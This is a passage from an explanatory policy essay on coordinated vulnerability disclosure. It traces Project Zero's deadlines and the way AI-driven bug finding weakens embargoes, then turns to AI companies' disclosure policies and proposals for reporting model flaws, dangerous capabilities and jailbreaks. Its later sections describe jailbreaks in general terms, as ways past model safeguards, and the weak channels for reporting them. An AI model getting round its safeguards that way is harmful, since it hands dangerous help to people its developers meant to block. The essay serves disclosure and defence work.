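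At the start of 2020, Project Zero said vendors had fixed 97.7% of flaws in time. By July 2025 the share was 96.9% of the 1,927 flaws counted since the grace period began, including 238 that vendors fixed during the grace period. If those 238 are not counted as fixed in time, the share falls to 84.5%, almost the same as the 85% reported in early 2015. The true 2015 share was lower than 85%, because that count left out flaws that had no fix. Even so, much of the apparent rise comes from allowing vendors 104 days instead of 90.

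Schoen (2022) calculated that vendors' average fix time fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. About half of that fall came from a catch-all group of vendors that each received fewer reports, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen cautioned that this group's improvement might reflect a change in what Project Zero chose to study. Microsoft's average fell only from 85 days to 76.

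These figures can't show that the deadline caused the improvement, because there is no comparable group of flaws that Project Zero reported without a deadline. Vendors were also changing their release schedules and testing methods for other reasons. Schoen noted that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as a special case, because the team is a trusted source and will publish if a fix is late. Project Zero said that some vendors did put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from vendors taking longer to fix flaws that others reported.

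Project Zero also found that one vendor had become 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product over seven years. This is better evidence because the product didn't change, although the vendor may have improved for other reasons. Arora and colleagues found that vendors patch faster once a flaw is public, so the deadline probably had some effect, but nobody has measured how large it was.

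### How AI weakened the case for waiting

An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. *SoK* points out that the usual 90-day embargo assumes discovery is scarce. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a private stock of vulnerabilities within a year. The same year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records for browsers and other software to estimate that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered each year. Both estimates imply that most flaws would stay private for 90 days.

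By spring 2026, independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, according to a message that Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, sent to the oss-security mailing list. He was supporting another contributor's view that anyone who finds a flaw with such a model should treat it as already public. Bagnall (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that perhaps a third of valid security bugs at Samba, which makes file-sharing software, were being reported more than once. The security company VulnCheck found several cases in which maintainers had apparently released a patch before Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported the flaw to them.

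Bagnall's figure of one third is a rough impression from one project, so it can't be compared directly with the yearly estimates from 2017. Also, the people who send duplicate reports aren't attackers, though attackers can use the same models.

Experiments suggest that rediscovery depends heavily on the software. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten cheaper models the files that contained flaws AI had already found. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, 18 of them in JavaScript or PHP, which are common on websites. None found another 11, nine of them in C, which is common in operating systems. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three stronger models looked for six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, even though each was given the right file. An attacker would also have to find the file, but could search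 for longer or wait for a better model.

AI also makes it faster to work out from a patch what the flaw was. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in Project Zero's *Policy and Disclosure* that it is now reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch is out. If so, withholding details for 30 days after a patch keeps them from defenders but not from capable attackers.

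The number of reports has risen too. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one.

Some of these changes favour earlier publication, and others weigh against it. If attackers can find a flaw on their own, secrecy protects users less. But if AI also makes it easy to turn a published report into a working attack, publishing an unpatched flaw does more harm than Project Zero used to assume. A shorter deadline therefore helps users only if vendors patch faster.

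### "Full X"

Project Zero announced on 13 November 2026 that it will publish each flaw a fixed number of days after the report, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The deadline is now 90 days and will drop to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The new rule removes the grace period and the extra time after a patch. The team will still track whether vendors have fixed flaws, but a fix no longer affects the publication date, so software can apply the rule automatically.

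Project Zero's current policy gives the example of a vendor that releases a patch 47 days after the report. The rules described so far would have very different results:

| Rule | Details published | Compared with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's default | Day 45 | 2 days before |
| Project Zero, 2014 to 2019 | About day 47 | About the same time |
| Project Zero, 2020 trial | Day 90 | 43 days after |
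| Project Zero, 90+30 | Day 77 | 30 days after |
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | 43 days after |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | 13 days after |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | 17 days before |

For this vendor, the new policy at first keeps the details private 13 days longer than 90+30 did. That is odd for a policy based on the view that secrecy after a patch has lost its value, although the vendor can ask for earlier publication. The 30-day limit will be a much bigger change. Of the eight vendors Schoen listed separately for 2019 to 2021, only Linux took under 30 days on average to fix a flaw. Apple averaged 69 days and Microsoft 83. Unless vendors have become much faster, Project Zero will publish far more unpatched flaws than it used to.

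The vendors Project Zero consulted warned that an immediate cut would expose unpatched flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Vendors might also have to fix flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones from other finders, and some might decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero chose to shorten the period in steps because it accepted that waiting still has some short-term benefit, and it wanted a schedule that was "challenging but realistic". Shortening it in steps addresses the fear of a sudden change and makes vendors less likely to give up. It does little about the order in which vendors fix flaws, since they will still tend to handle a report with a deadline before one without.

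A few exceptions to the deadline remain. If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero publishes after seven days. It can publish immediately if someone else has made the details public. It may also extend a deadline when publication would probably cause very widespread harm that a delay could prevent. It has done so five times in 12 years, affecting ten of the 2,103 cases it had counted by July 2025. Four of the ten were flaws in Exynos phone modems. The longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors.

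### The AI companies' own deadlines

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the flaws its models find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic gave much the same reasons as Project Zero: models can help write patches, and it was seeing more rediscovery, though it published no rate.

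Anthropic gives less serious flaws more time and generally accepts the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity. Project Zero rejects severity as a basis for its deadline because an attacker is just as likely to find a minor flaw. Anthropic will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch, down from 45. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says it may also give a vendor that is making progress 14 more days. With that extension, a patch on day 47 would be in time for a moderate flaw but three days late for a severe one. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

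Maintainers were already far behind. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and maintainers had patched 97, according to counts that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to oss-security in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 patches. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number unpatched grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of the unpatched reports were recent. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 reports without an outside check, so some may not be real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had lowered its total after discovering that many of its findings duplicated each other.

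Anthropic says it agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports, and supplies a proposed patch where it can. When a few volunteers have more reports than they can read, this should help more than a deadline. Anthropic had not strictly enforced its own 90-day limit. By November, some severe flaws had passed the limit without Anthropic publishing them, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Vendors have less reason to hurry when the finder doesn't enforce its deadline.

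OpenAI had decided against deadlines in June 2025. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it reasoned that its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix well. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently, or if OpenAI judges that the public interest requires it. Like RFPolicy, this policy leaves the finder to judge the vendor's effort, and it sets no fixed limit on how long a diligent vendor can take.

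## Which features AI researchers proposed to copy, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, AI researchers and policy writers have tried to apply the rules for disclosing software flaws to research results, to dangerous capabilities of new models, and to flaws in models that people already use. The rules assume that somebody can fix the problem while it is still secret. The developer of a hosted chatbot can sometimes do that for every user at once, but there may be nobody who can fix a problem created by a research result.

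### Research results

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, comments and product reviews. It released them in stages, the largest in November, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term Microsoft had dropped more than eight years earlier.

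OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 was only loosely analogous to coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Coordinated disclosure gives a vendor time to fix a flaw, but OpenAI had made GPT-2 itself, and the weakness lay in readers, who tend to assume that a person wrote what they are reading. The delay gave others time to study misuse and build detectors, but there was no patch whose release would end it.

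*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how critics used the same analogy to argue for openness. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, and released it, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to know the attack. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but argued that researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse, as in information security. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a replica of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile. Gokaslan added that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

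Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were applying conclusions that often hold for software but may not hold for AI. They asked whether a given publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from a result they would have found anyway or can't use. They gain most when they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Releasing code also helps less skilled attackers, and releasing trained weights helps those who can't afford to train a model.

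Publishing a result helps defenders if they didn't already know it and if publication draws more people into looking for a fix. But an effective fix has to exist and be practical to distribute widely. Software usually meets these conditions. A vendor can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and many programs update themselves. Other people are also fairly likely to find the same flaw independently.

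Disclosure helps defenders less in other fields than it does in software. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace master-key systems, one building at a time. Publishing nuclear research helps defenders even less, because a centrifuge design helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

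Shevlane and Dafoe gave three reasons to think that AI research often resembles these cases more than software:

- AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to patch. In 2019 criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice, and wouldn't want to.
- Detectors may not help much. Attackers can train a model to evade them, and screening every phone call for fake voices would require surveillance and produce false alarms.
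- The defenders are often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and might well have found the result themselves. Many attackers could not have.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. Their test left out the other benefits of open science, so a result could fail it and still be worth publishing.

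The best reply to the case for withholding a result is that another group may soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to disregard that possibility and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. But a single laboratory can't impose a rule on the field. If two students can reproduce a model within months, withholding it delays attackers only briefly, and defenders lose an early warning. This reply is strong for results that many groups can reproduce cheaply, as with GPT-2, but much weaker when only a few laboratories have the necessary models.

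### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI-discovered weaknesses in cryptography tested both arguments. HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message), was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that its Mythos Preview model found in about 60 hours. The attack cut the expected work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

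Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June. On 28 July, it published its findings and notified the public mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so withdrawing it fixed the problem completely and immediately.

The attack was also easy to check because, as *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) points out, Anthropic could hand over the code and let anyone confirm that it recovered keys. A second result, against a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, took the model a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to check. An embargo on findings like that has to allow time for checking as well as for a fix.

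The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the internet was already moving to new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). That move had become urgent by 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods.

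No single vendor can patch this. NIST's post-quantum standards offer a replacement because they rely on different mathematics, but every organisation has to install it in its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem first, had planned to take several years to migrate. They now expect to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. Even their migration may take much longer than Project Zero's 90 days, and organisations with less money and no early notice will probably need longer still. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching won't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

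In this case, Shevlane and Dafoe's test supports telling everyone to migrate while keeping the method secret. But without the method, outsiders can't judge how urgent the danger is, and the companies have given no date for releasing the details.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause, though the companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

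Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Keeping a result secret allows time to migrate. Stopping the research allows no such time if others continue, and it also loses the warning that a discovery would give. But each new attack is another secret that someone could steal, which is a reason to limit who works on such attacks.

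### Dangerous capabilities

In June 2024, policy researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a process called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. They used "dual-use capability" to mean an ability of an AI model that poses a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, though some of these abilities also help defenders. They based the process loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, keeping its finders and coordinator but replacing the vendor with a wider group of "defenders".

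A finder could be the developer, an evaluator it had hired, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder would report to a coordinator, preferably one inside the US government. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to whoever could respond. Recipients might include CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, for a cyber capability and companies that make DNA to order for a biological one. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learned of the capability.

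In one of the two worked scenarios, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure so that they can be patched. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

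The scenario depends on a year's lead and on operators who can patch flaws as fast as the model finds them. Anthropic's models have since found thousands of flaws in open-source software, as the scenario assumed, but maintainers have fallen far behind in patching them. Cyber capabilities are also an unusually favourable case because the same model can find flaws for attackers and defenders, whereas a model that helps design a pathogen doesn't necessarily help anyone make a vaccine.

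The proposal asked Congress to create the coordinator and to strengthen developers' duty to report. An executive order already required some reporting, but the proposal expressed doubt that the order's legal basis would hold, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The cryptography findings still followed a similar route, which relied on the cooperation of the two companies that had them. The findings went from the companies to the government, and then to everyone else as advice to migrate.

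### Flaws in deployed models

Like ordinary software, a deployed model has a developer who can receive a report. But Lohn and Hoffman (2022) identified four differences in *Securing AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Fixes are often partial and expensive. Many systems stay vulnerable because the vendor can't or won't fix them, sometimes because a defence against one attack makes another easier. A model that adapts to its user may have a flaw that no other copy has. Published exploits often fail outside the laboratory.

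In one competition to protect image classifiers against deceptive inputs, the winning entry lowered accuracy from 79% to 62% and still misclassified such inputs more than half the time. OpenAI once left a known bug in GPT-3 because retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

Lohn and Hoffman wanted finders to inform users as well as vendors, and to describe ways to reduce the risk when there was no patch. They also wanted finders to supply working exploits, which CERT/CC had refused to distribute in 2000. They reasoned that a user might have no other way to test a customised model, and they considered sharing exploits fairly safe because the exploits were unreliable. That second argument fits image classifiers better than today's chatbots, because people share methods of attacking chatbots that work.

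#### What counts as a flaw

Software vendors and finders can usually agree that a flaw that lets someone read a stranger's inbox is a vulnerability. It is harder to say when a model's mistake deserves a report, because every model makes mistakes. For example, a spam filter is expected to miss an occasional email, but an easy, repeatable way to get past it is a problem.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed defining flaws by reference to the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. The card would state the model's intent (what it is for) and its scope, including known problems the developer doesn't plan to fix. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. A finder would submit examples, and the developer would check them against the card. Accepted flaws would go into a public register called Common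 Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE, the list that gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier.

Cattell and colleagues proposed that finders could appeal to an independent panel if the developer rejected their report. The panel could examine the developer's confidential data, which matters for claims of bias because a few selected examples can make a fair model look unfair. The researchers wanted to avoid settling such claims through public disputes.

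Developers write their own cards, so a developer could exclude most complaints by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues tried to limit this with a rule that any sufficiently common use of a general-purpose model would be in scope, even if the developer had never mentioned it. They planned to test the process at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judged in *FLARE-AI* that the event showed that such structured evaluation is feasible at scale. Because the event was organised with a willing developer, it can't show how an unwilling one would behave.

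#### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues worked on an earlier obstacle: finders often don't know where to send a report. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. A finder whose discovery affected several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

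FLARE-AI, an open-source form developed after consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations, produces one report for many recipients. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs reports of such material to specialised authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Other reports require only six fields, though the form offers up to 30. The finder can download the finished report or send it to selected developers, coordinators and databases, including CERT/CC.

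FLARE-AI copies the coordinator's work of passing on reports, but not negotiation or publication. It can deliver a report to ten companies, but none of them has to act on it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

#### Reporting jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complained in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who find jailbreaks have almost nowhere to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Both find jailbreaks, so they know the problem firsthand and would also benefit from better reporting terms.

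By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finders had to be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a serious jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply.

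Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that elicit help with cyberattacks from its Fable 5 model. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attributed this openness to pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities.

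AI researchers proposed that developers accept reports all year and publish their criteria for rating severity. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but finders could inform governments and other affected developers. Finders could also describe their work publicly in general terms after a fix or a set period. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, alert all affected developers at once under an embargo, and publish statistics on how long fixes took.

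Their plan assumes that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, which seems to contradict Lohn and Hoffman. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across disciplines. Both views can be right. A company that hosts its own model can block a particular technique for all users without waiting for them to install anything. But research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models, so blocking one may leave many others. A developer that has released its model's weights also can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

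### Publication without the developer's consent

Finders of software flaws gained leverage because they could publish without the vendor's consent. The AI proposals only partly copy this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave come closest, since they would let a finder publish a general account after the disclosure period, even without a fix. They don't say how many days that period would last. Cattell and colleagues would let their panel decide that a problem outside a model's stated scope warrants public disclosure, but their process depends on developers agreeing to take part. The 2024 proposal on capabilities would let finders bypass the developer, but by reporting to the government. FLARE-AI lets the finder decide whether to publish.

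Unlike a typical Project Zero report, a working jailbreak may be all that someone needs to do harm, because it gets dangerous help from a model directly. This justifies keeping the prompts secret, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to respond. Anthropic sets disclosure deadlines for other people's software, yet its weapons-related programme forbids finders from disclosing even a resolved jailbreak without the company's consent.

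Some researchers have applied the software disclosure rule directly to AI. Cattell and colleagues cite a team that told OpenAI in 2023 about a flaw that made ChatGPT reveal training data, then waited 90 days before publishing.

| Feature | Who proposed copying it for AI | Adopted by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | All the 2024 and 2026 proposals | Partly. Several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes |
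| Coordinator | The 2024 capabilities proposal (in government); Barton-Cooper and Gleave (independent) | Partly. CERT/CC accepts AI vulnerabilities, but the proposed jailbreak clearinghouse doesn't exist |
| Standard form | Cattell and colleagues; Longpre and colleagues; the 2024 capabilities proposal | FLARE-AI is available, but its use is voluntary |
| Public register | Cattell and colleagues | Partly. Separate databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities exist, without a common standard |
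| Legal protection for finders | Cattell and colleagues; Longpre and colleagues; the 2024 capabilities proposal, for reports to government | Partly. Existing protections may not cover jailbreaks |
| Fixed deadline | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, without a number of days | Not as a general rule. Some finders have applied 90 days themselves |
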